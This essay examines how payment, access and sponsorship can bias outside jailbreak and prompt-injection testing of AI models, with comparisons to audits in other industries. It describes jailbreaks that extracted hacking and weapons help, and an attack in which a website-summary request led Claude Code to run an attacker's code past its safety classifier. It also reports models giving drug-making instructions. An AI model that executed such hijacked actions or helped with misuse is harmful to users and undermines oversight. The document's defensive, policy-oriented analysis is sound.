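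Anthropic said on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Three days earlier, its system card had reported that UK AISI could get answers to single questions in areas such as vulnerability discovery and exploitation. The two statements are consistent only because Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak strictly, as one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks, including long ones that the model carries out as an agent. Under FAR.AI's rule, UK AISI's technique would count as universal if it worked on 75% of FAR.AI's hacking questions. UK AISI hasn't published its success rate, so outsiders can't tell whether it would.

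After the episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The rating depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is rated 0, no matter how well it works.

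The draft scale is a better way to discuss severity than arguing over the word "universal", and it would have helped in June. But it also changes what a reassuring statement means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, says the company has found no evidence of a *critical* jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, which is a narrower claim than the one it made in June. On the draft scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets no points for being easy to obtain. A universal jailbreak that one researcher found and kept private would therefore probably rate below critical, and Anthropic's statement would still be true.

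The same system card reports that outside testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. In four sessions, its testers produced a working exploit by combining Fable 5.1's output with work from a less capable model. Anthropic says that its policy allowed each of the requests Fable 5.1 answered, and that weaker models could probably have produced comparable results on their own. A judge scoring those answers one at a time might have recorded no successes, even though the testers got working exploits.

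## How can the evaluator's relationship to the developer shape the result?

Anthropic chose the outside testers whose results appear in its system cards, arranged their access and wrote the published account of their findings. The results may be accurate, but anyone relying on a result of zero successes should know who asked for the test, who paid for it and who could have kept a worse result private.

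| Relationship to the developer | Example | What the evaluator stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned and paid | Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code for Anthropic | More work from the same client |
| Sponsored | Gray Swan's public contests | Sponsors for the next contest |
| Dependent on the developer for access | UK AISI's tests of unreleased safeguards | Access to the next model |
| Independent | GAO's covert tests | Findings that justify the effort |
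| Rival developer | OpenAI's tests of Claude | A favourable comparison with its own models |
| Seller of security products | Cisco's and 0DIN's tests | Customers who think models need more protection |

One organisation can have several of these relationships at once, and they don't reliably predict the result. Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 while it was a major investor in Anthropic. Holistic AI sells software for AI governance, yet it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a perfect score.

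### Where influence can enter

A developer that commissions a test has the most influence over the result before testing starts. It can choose the product, the version, the settings and the kinds of attack, and an honest tester will then report accurate results for conditions that suit the developer. Sellers of security products have the same freedom, and Cisco's researchers used it to choose prompts that were likely to succeed.

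The developer may also decide what counts as a success. When Trajectory Labs' testers produced a working exploit with help from Fable 5.1, Anthropic answered that its policy allowed every request the model had granted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that OpenAI and Anthropic use rubrics that participants can't see to grade bounty submissions about weapons. They think developers are tempted to understate a jailbreak's severity because companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing.

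A developer can make a test stronger by giving the evaluator more access, as OpenAI did when it switched off account bans for UK AISI. But an institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer, which can refuse to let it test the next model if it dislikes the findings. This pressure doesn't always suppress bad results. Anthropic's own system card reported UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5.

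Testers with no relationship to the developer have other problems. Probing for harmful answers breaks the developer's usage policies, so uninvited researchers risk losing their account or facing legal trouble. The developer may also ignore what they report. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

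Confidentiality agreements matter most when a developer announces that nobody has found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose what they find without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the jailbreak. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. Some secrecy is necessary, because criminals can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Without a time limit, though, the people best placed to contradict a developer's claim may be legally unable to do so. Anthropic has since opened an unpaid programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing.

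If an evaluator shows the developer a draft, the developer can correct mistakes, such as a wrong setting. The developer might also press for gentler wording, or fix the weakness and ask for another run. Readers see only the final version, so they can't tell which of these happened unless the evaluator tells them.

A developer that chooses which results to publish can report zero successes even if every test was honest. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 1% of the time and each test consists of 100 independent attempts. A single test has a 37% chance of finding no successes. A developer that commissions five such tests has a 90% chance of getting at least one zero, even though the five tests together would find five successes on average. There's no evidence that any developer named here has done this, but outsiders couldn't rule it out without a list of all the tests the developer had commissioned.

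The hope of repeat business can affect all these choices, even if nobody asks for a favour. Trajectory Labs tested at least three Anthropic products (Fable 5, Claude Code and Fable 5.1) in the summer of 2026. A company in that position has a reason to keep its client happy, but it also has a reason to find real problems, because a developer that wants to fix its product has little use for a tester who misses them.

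### The zero for Auto Mode

Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before most actions. In Auto Mode, a classifier checks the actions instead and blocks those that look destructive or otherwise unsafe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7, announced that new sessions on several plans would start in this mode a week later, and cited an outside test of prompt injection to support the decision. Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, but a result of zero successes in a test the developer commissioned raises the same questions for both.

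The tester was Trajectory Labs, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). In its job advertisement *AI Red Teamer*, the company describes itself as a "stealth AI security startup working with leading AI companies". Its business therefore seems to depend heavily on the firms whose products it tests.

Anthropic disclosed a good deal about the method. Trajectory Labs withheld the 72 scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as a success if it would have caused an irreversible harm outside the test, such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud. The attacks had been tuned against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. For comparison, Trajectory Labs also tested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

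| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with OpenAI's Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

The second row makes the first much less informative about Auto Mode. If "latest models" means the same three, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto Mode had almost nothing left to block, so the test mostly measured the models' own resistance. OpenAI's Auto-review had many more successful attacks to block. Turning it on cut successes from about 137 to 42 out of 720, so it stopped many attacks but missed many others.

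Other figures in the announcement are more informative about the classifier, and none of them is zero. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got through, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it, using some attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

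Not every programmer was convinced by the zero. On August 8, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He also described a kind of attack that he didn't see how any version of Auto Mode could stop.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has spent years attacking AI agents, tested whether the result would hold up against a targeted attack. Writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), he reported on August 26 in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an ordinary request to summarise a website could end with Claude Code running an attacker's code. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts behind the success rates of 60% to 80%: three successes in five runs for the main version, and three in five and four in five for two others.

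Those samples are so small that three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger's own caveat that his results are "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". He was also free to refine the attack before counting, and a researcher who tries to break a product and fails is less likely to write about it. His percentages therefore measure how reliably one finished attack worked, not how often attacks on Claude Code succeed.

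Even so, chance can't explain the gap between Rehberger's result and the commissioned one. If the ten repeats of each scenario count as one observation, the commissioned test is consistent with a success rate of up to 4.1%. At that rate, an attack would succeed three or more times in only about one of every 1,500 sets of five runs. Rehberger's attack was also of a different kind from those in the test.

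### What commissioning explains

An unpaid tester who ran the same 72 scenarios would almost certainly have found nothing either. The attacks in those scenarios were fixed in advance and tuned against an older model, whereas Rehberger built his for the specific product he was attacking. His attack may also have fallen outside the test's scope. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, accepted a reader's point that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed instructions from the website. The attacker set up the environment so that a sensible action had a harmful effect. A thorough set of prompt injection scenarios could leave out such an attack without being biased towards the client.

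The task Trajectory Labs was set probably explains more of the zero result than its fee does. Its other work also suggests that it was willing to find failures. It had already got past Fable 5's safeguards when it had about five days and a free choice of methods, and Anthropic published that result. If Anthropic had given it the same freedom with Auto Mode, it might well have found something like Rehberger's attack.

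Commissioning had more influence on how the zero was presented to the public. Anthropic decided to have prompt injection tested, published the result in a product announcement and wrote the description. The announcement doesn't include the fee, the contract's terms on publication or the results for each scenario, and Rehberger noted that the evaluation didn't seem to have a published benchmark name. Other researchers can't rerun the evaluation or tell, for example, whether the 72 scenarios were very different from one another or variations on a few ideas.

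Anthropic had another outside result for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic published that figure in the model's system card but left it out of the announcement. The omission is defensible, since the announcement was about Claude Code and the benchmark covers prompt injection more generally. Still, a customer who read only the announcement would have seen the better number.

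The comparison with OpenAI deserves the same scrutiny. Some choices seem fair or even generous to OpenAI, such as running GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models only at "high". Both companies' agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built. This treated them alike but left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. By the time Anthropic published, OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic said in a footnote could change the results.

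Anthropic told Rehberger that Auto Mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, which The Next Web quotes, the company called it "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic closed his report as "Informative", a label for reports that don't call for a fix. According to Crosley, Anthropic holds that the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network connections.

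Rehberger thinks this reply is inconsistent with the publicity about 0.00%. Crosley considers the reply honest but objects to the publicity, because the number was the result of one test and Anthropic should not have marketed it as a property of the product. Crosley's objection seems right, though the announcement was more careful than the publicity. It said that Auto Mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review important changes to live systems themselves. Its main claim was that Auto Mode is at least as safe as a typical user clicking through permission prompts. Rehberger's attack doesn't refute that claim, because people who approve nearly every prompt might have approved his steps too.

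Anthropic tightened Auto Mode in early September but didn't claim in the release notes that the changes would stop Rehberger's attack. In late October the company announced that it would make Auto Mode the default in most Claude apps on the same kinds of plan.

### FAR.AI, consultant and critic

FAR.AI ranks the models of companies that may also be its customers. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper write that it tests models before deployment for many frontier developers. According to its research page, *AI Security & Red-Teaming*, its testing before and after release has helped various developers improve their safeguards.

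FAR.AI's consulting policy, on a page titled *We are committed to transparency*, is meant to limit the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by AI developers. FAR.AI may not get more than 10% of its total annual revenue from for-profit AI developers or charities acting for them. It charges these companies market rates where practical, so that donors don't subsidise them. Its leaders must approve each engagement.

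The cap means that FAR.AI could lose every commercial client and keep at least 90% of its income. A company that lives on such contracts has much less protection. But the cap applies to the whole organisation, not to the testing team, and it sets no separate limit for any one client. If FAR.AI earned $20 million in a year, a single developer could provide $2 million, which might pay for much of a red team. The policy also doesn't mention donations from individuals who own shares in AI companies. And a cap on revenue can't limit how much FAR.AI depends on developers for access to models, which may matter more than money to researchers who want to test models before anyone else.

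FAR.AI may sign confidentiality agreements and let clients own the work it does for them, so it often can't discuss its tests of unreleased models. But it promises never to sign anything that would endanger its freedom to comment on publicly available models, and it reports turning down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It may hold back a finding to prevent harm, for instance until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors.

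These terms protect the leaderboard, which covers only public models. But if FAR.AI developed an attack under a contract that gave the client ownership, it might have to leave that attack out of a public test, which would help the client's score. This probably had little effect on the July results, because FAR.AI took most of the leaderboard's techniques from public sources.

The policy also promises to make clear whether research is independent and unpaid or draws on paid consulting, for example in a paper's acknowledgements. In the leaderboard report's acknowledgements, Timm and colleagues thank two firms that helped check the harmful requests. They do not state there or in the main text whether FAR.AI has done paid work for any of the four companies it ranks. They do say that their security recommendations draw partly on lessons from FAR.AI's red-teaming of frontier models, which could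 include paid work.

FAR.AI has promised to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting work with for-profit developers. Its policy page gives no figure, and the latest tax filing available there is for 2024.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had zero universal jailbreaks, while SpaceXAI's and Google's had hundreds. If Anthropic and OpenAI were FAR.AI's clients and the other two weren't, the difference could have several explanations. FAR.AI's advice might have made the clients' models safer, as intended. The clients might have seen some of FAR.AI's techniques in private tests and blocked those in particular. Or FAR.AI might have tested those models less rigorously. Without a sentence naming the clients, readers can't tell whether they need to consider these explanations.

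Leniency is the least likely of the three. FAR.AI tested every model with the same 1,500 variants and the same automated judge, which left little room for favouritism during testing. It had more discretion over the design. The 75% threshold and the focus on weapons and hacking both suit companies that have invested in defences against such misuse, but Timm and colleagues give reasons for these choices that are unrelated to clients.

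FAR.AI's leaders have also been willing to embarrass the developers of the top-scoring models. About three weeks after the tests, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that somebody had found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a zero on Gleave's leaderboard. In the same article, they attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's confidentiality terms and complained that developers dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings and won't commit to acting on them.

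Before publishing the leaderboard, FAR.AI sent the unredacted report to frontier companies so that they could correct factual errors and improve their security. It also gave the affected companies full transcripts of successful jailbreaks. Companies need this information to fix the problems, and a right to correct facts gives them much less control than a right of approval. Timm and colleagues don't say what changes the companies requested. A short list of requests and responses would have taken little effort and shown whether anyone had tried to influence the conclusions.

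### Contests that the labs help to fund

Gray Swan has reasons to want both high and low attack success rates. It sells a product that protects AI systems while they run, and businesses are more likely to buy it if they worry about attacks. It also sells testing to developers, who may prefer low rates. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* lists private red-teaming, custom contests and comparisons with other companies' models among these services. These interests may partly cancel out, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

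Gray Swan's contests show how a sponsor's influence can be limited. In one held in spring 2025, thousands of people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to misbehave, and about 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. According to Gray Swan (2025), UK AISI was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs contributed to the $171,800 prize fund.

The contest gave its sponsors few ways to influence the results, although the eight models with the lowest attack success rates all came from two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking and earned prizes by breaking models, so they had no reason to spare a sponsor's. UK AISI helped calibrate the automated judge and decided all the appeals that needed a person. Some sponsors' models also did poorly, including one version of OpenAI's o3-mini, which came 19th out of 22.

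The labs had more influence over what the public learned afterwards. At their request, Gray Swan kept the names of seven models secret. Attackers succeeded in 2.99% to 4.64% of chats with these models, which ranked between ninth and 18th. No Google model is named, although Google DeepMind was a sponsor. Some of the seven may be Google's, and some may be prototypes that never went on sale. Without the names, readers can see how vulnerable the models were but can't tell which products, if any, to avoid.

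Sponsoring labs also received the full set of attacks, which they could use to test their next models. This is useful for safety and a good reason for a lab to contribute, but it also means sponsors have seen attacks that their competitors haven't. If Gray Swan later reused attacks from the same contest in a benchmark, the sponsors' models could do better for that reason alone. The company would need to reserve some attacks that no lab had received, or report the results for those separately.

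### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models to keep them from interfering with the tests, so the results describe the models more than the products customers used.

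An evaluator that competes with the developer has a motive to find failures, but it may also hold back because the developer is testing the evaluator's models at the same time. The published results don't show much sign of either. OpenAI reported that the Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini on its jailbreak tests, but also that Claude performed about as well as o3 in one scenario after OpenAI corrected for its automated judge's mistakes. If OpenAI had only wanted its own models to look better, it could have published the uncorrected score.

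Anthropic was also willing to praise a competitor. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 showed the most robust behaviour in Anthropic's tests. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

Unequal familiarity with the models was a bigger problem than hostility between the companies. OpenAI acknowledged that each company knew its own models far better, which made a fair comparison difficult. In one test of whether a user could talk a model out of its standing instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that its red-teamers had developed against particular models. Claude did better than o3, but OpenAI pointed out that the attacks had been aimed at its own models and that Claude might have weaknesses the test didn't cover. The same caution applies to any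 test that a developer builds for its own models and then runs on a competitor's.

OpenAI said in the introduction that it had since launched GPT-5, which it described as substantially better at resisting misuse. That may have been true, but Anthropic hadn't tested GPT-5 in the exchange.

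## Does payment bias evaluators, and which arrangements reduce the bias?

Nobody appears to have measured whether paying the tester changes the result of a jailbreak test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) comes closest, with a simulation in which an evaluator collects fees from the companies it evaluates. The simulation covers AI evaluation in general, and it was run too few times to establish any effect. The useful evidence comes from other fields in which companies pay someone to check their work.

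Comparing existing paid and unpaid jailbreak tests wouldn't show whether payment biases evaluators, because the tests can differ in other ways. Rehberger's tests of Claude Code's Auto Mode, for example, differed from the commissioned test in the attack and the method as well as in who paid. A paid tester with more access will also find more failures and look stricter, which can hide any leniency caused by payment. Developers that commission tests may also have better safeguards, in which case their models would do well under an honest tester too.

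A fair experiment would randomly assign testers to be paid by the developer or by a neutral fund, and give them all the same model, access, hours and rule for success. If testers paid by the neutral fund broke the model in 60% of tests and those paid by the developer did so in 40%, the experiment would need about 97 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models, so the field may not be able to spare enough people for nearly 200 parallel tests.

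### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditor bias concerns pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and the plants choose and pay the auditors. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

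*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the state regulator at 473 plants. They randomly put 233 plants under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges' readings.

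The clearest sign of false reporting was the number of readings just under the legal limit. The table shows what share of readings for one pollutant, particles from boiler chimneys, fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for these particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a plant meeting the limit. The new system cut that to roughly 5%. Plants under the new system also polluted less, mostly because the worst polluters reduced their emissions.

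Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants they had been assigned to. The bias came largely from the arrangement, so a model developer can't remove it just by choosing testers with a good reputation.

Other parts of the trial apply less well to jailbreak testing. A chimney has a true level of pollution, which a second team can measure ten days later. The result of a jailbreak test depends on how hard the tester searches, so a tester can truthfully report zero successes after a weak search. Plants also paid the Gujarat auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000. This suggests that many auditors skipped some of the readings, which is much cruder than going easy on a client. There is no evidence that jailbreak testers do anything like this.

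The clients' motives also differ. A plant wanted a report that would keep the regulator away, whereas a developer that commissions a private test before release may want to find the model's flaws. That motive weakens once the developer needs the result to advertise the model or comply with a law.

### Drug companies and their own trials

Medicine has far more data on funding bias, but no experiment that tests for it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to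 reach a favourable overall conclusion, though the reviewers rated this evidence low quality.

Some of the gap could have a cause other than bias, since a company has good reason to pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work, and nobody assigned the sponsors at random. The reviewers still attribute the gap to sponsorship, and think the flaws that standard bias checks look for can't explain it. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of those checks and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment).

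The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists the framing of the question and the design of the study among the ways a sponsor can influence a result. A developer can influence a jailbreak test in the same way when it decides which harms and attacks the test will cover. The testers can then follow the procedure correctly and still get a result that makes the model look more resistant than it is, so certifying tests by checking that the procedure was followed may miss this bias.

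Conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. Readers of a commissioned jailbreak test should therefore look at the counts before the summary, especially if the developer wrote the summary.

A jailbreak test counts bad events, much as a drug trial counts side effects, so the review's closest comparison is the one on harms. That comparison is also the review's weakest, because only four papers made it and their combined ratio of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. With an interval that wide, sponsorship could make a product look much safer or have no effect, so the medical evidence doesn't show how much a sponsor's money lowers a count of failures.

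### Who pays for credit ratings

Companies that borrow by issuing bonds usually pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, used an Indian rule that made agencies disclose what else they sold to the companies they rated. Many companies had ratings from several agencies, so Baghai and Becker could compare the rating from an agency that also sold the company consulting with the rating from one that didn't.

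In an early draft of the work, rating agencies that earned money from selling a company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average (a notch is one step on the rating scale), and the difference was larger when they earned more. Among companies with the same rating, those that had bought other services defaulted more often, so their higher ratings were not due to lower risk.

A tester that also advises developers on safeguards might be strict about a small testing contract but reluctant to upset a client that buys a lot of consulting. FAR.AI caps its total income from developers, but the cap allows it to do both kinds of work for the same company.

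Letting companies choose the agency that rates them can bias ratings, as can having them pay for the rating. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* reports that agencies which tend to favour a particular company are more likely to rate its new bonds, especially bonds with only one rating. Companies also often hold back a less favourable rating until they have sold the bond. Both effects were strongest for complicated bonds, which are harder to rate. Jailbreak tests are also hard to judge, and developers often publish only one per product.

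Banning payments to evaluators would not stop a company from testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best score. Before Meta released Llama 4, it privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from anonymous models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites an estimate that testing 20 versions raises the expected best score by about 50 points.

Having someone other than the rated company pay does not reliably remove bias. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. Of the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid agency, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. An experiment in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that agencies working for investors are likely to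 lean towards what those investors want, though less so when the rated company's own investors are likely to scrutinise the rating.

An insurer or a large customer who paid for jailbreak tests would also have preferences about the results. Brundage and colleagues think insurers have strong reasons to want accurate results, which is plausible, but an insurer might also welcome an alarming report that justified a higher premium.

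Credit ratings are easier to check than jailbreak test results. Investors can see which bonds default, so they eventually learn which agencies were too generous. Somebody who gets help with a weapon from a chatbot won't announce it, so a lenient tester could keep a good reputation for years.

### What the remedies would cost

In Gujarat, a common pool paid auditors nearly twice what plants had been paying them, because the old price didn't cover honest work. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the whole reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. A pool for testing language models would spend most of its money on skilled people's time. Computing would cost less, and FAR.AI's random search against Gemini, for example, cost about $5,000. Brundage and colleagues suggest an industry levy as one source of money. Whoever runs the pool decides who gets the work,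 so testers might try to please the administrator. If an industry body ran it, the original conflict of interest would return.

**Random assignment** stops a developer from choosing a lenient tester, but it can send a cybersecurity team to test safeguards against helping with nerve agents. Testers would have to be drawn from teams qualified for the particular harm, and for some harms there may be only two or three. Developers would also have to give sensitive access to people they hadn't chosen, and under a voluntary system they can refuse. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's systems.

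Nobody knows how well either remedy works alone. The Gujarat trial introduced all its changes together, and Duflo and colleagues think some of them would fail on their own. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with a fixed fee. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution rose sharply when those payments began, but the researchers hadn't randomised the timing.

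A second team could replay the first team's attacks and score the answers again. This would catch false reports and a bad judge, but catching a half-hearted search would require the second team to run its own. If each team has a 60% chance of finding a jailbreak that exists, and their chances are independent, the risk of missing it falls from 40% to 16%. A second search roughly doubles the cost, and more people learn how to break the model. The second check must also be quick. Claude Opus 5.5's answers to harmless biology questions changed substantially within a week, so the ten-day delay that was fine for a factory may be too long for a model.

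A cheaper way to test effort is to change something secretly and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention this as a theoretical alternative to their repeat visits. For a jailbreak test, the developer could weaken a filter in one of the versions it supplies, with a third party overseeing. A tester who reports zero successes on that version wasn't looking hard enough. The developer would have to build the weakened version and keep it away from the public, and the tester would waste some time on a weakness that customers will never face. That seems worthwhile to learn whether a zero came from a serious search.

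To register a test, the tester would record the model version, the access, the hours and the rule for success before starting. Brundage and colleagues recommend this because it prevents people from changing the question after seeing the answer. If every test had to be registered, the register would also expose a developer that published only its best result. The paperwork takes little effort, but a fixed plan can stop a red-teamer from following up a promising and unexpected result. The register could set the conditions but let the red-teamer choose attacks during the test, and sensitive details could stay sealed until the developer has had time to fix any problems.

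If the tester has the right to publish, the developer can't hide a bad result. A fixed delay before publication gives the developer time to block the jailbreak. A delay does little for open-weight models, because copies already downloaded stay vulnerable. For those models, the tester may need to publish the success rate but keep the method secret indefinitely.

A legal safe harbour would let uninvited researchers test models without fear of a lawsuit or a ban. Brundage and colleagues would limit it to researchers who follow established good practice. Without such conditions, someone caught planning an attack could claim to be a researcher. Developers would also need staff to tell researchers from attackers, and the staff would sometimes make mistakes.

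The largest cost of independence is lost access, which can make an uninvited tester's zero *weaker* evidence than a paid tester's.

Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment for evaluators would spoil a test of defences that work across a whole service, such as detecting one user who splits a harmful project among several accounts. An evaluator exempt from account bans, for example, can't find out whether the bans work. Developers need tests done both with and without their cooperation, and the cooperative tests would be much more trustworthy if developers were required to give evaluators access rather than choosing whether to.

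### The rules in 2026

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for risks such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. The evaluations must also examine how well the models' safeguards resist jailbreaking.

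The chapter says evaluators should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Trajectory Labs had much less time for Fable 5. After release, developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access. They may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

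A developer can skip the pre-release test if the model is about as safe as an earlier one that has already passed the process, or if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The chapter's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. With so few qualified testers, the second exemption could apply quite often, although a developer that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

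The ban on retaliation protects evaluators who got access from the developer under its published criteria, but it doesn't clearly cover a stranger who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers. Signing the code remained optional, and Brundage and colleagues noted in January that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

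American state laws have concentrated on disclosure, which by itself leaves developers free to choose the tester, the terms and the fee. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside evaluators, and to report how far those evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but it doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Transparency Coalition is more enthusiastic about what the states have done in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying its law to matter well beyond the state.

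The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would require independent audits of AI models. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety framework committed it to outside stress tests of safeguards only where the company judged that a release warranted them and good testers were available. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

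Evaluators have started writing their own professional rules. Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and AVERI (a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies), founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, bars payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, has also published guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare.

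The most ambitious proposal comes from AVERI, which Brundage leads, and sets out four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and level 2 requires more inside information and relies less on the company's word. At level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do an audit at level 3 or 4. Under the proposal, lead auditors could not hold shares in the company they audit, people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers, and an oversight body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the co-authors have an interest in the proposal because they work for organisations that would probably get some of the auditing work.

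Brundage and colleagues don't settle who should pay auditors. They consider a fee that doesn't depend on the result insufficient, because the auditor may still hope for the next contract, and they wanted progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026. The arrangement that followed in December was closer to the old one, in which labs hire their own auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

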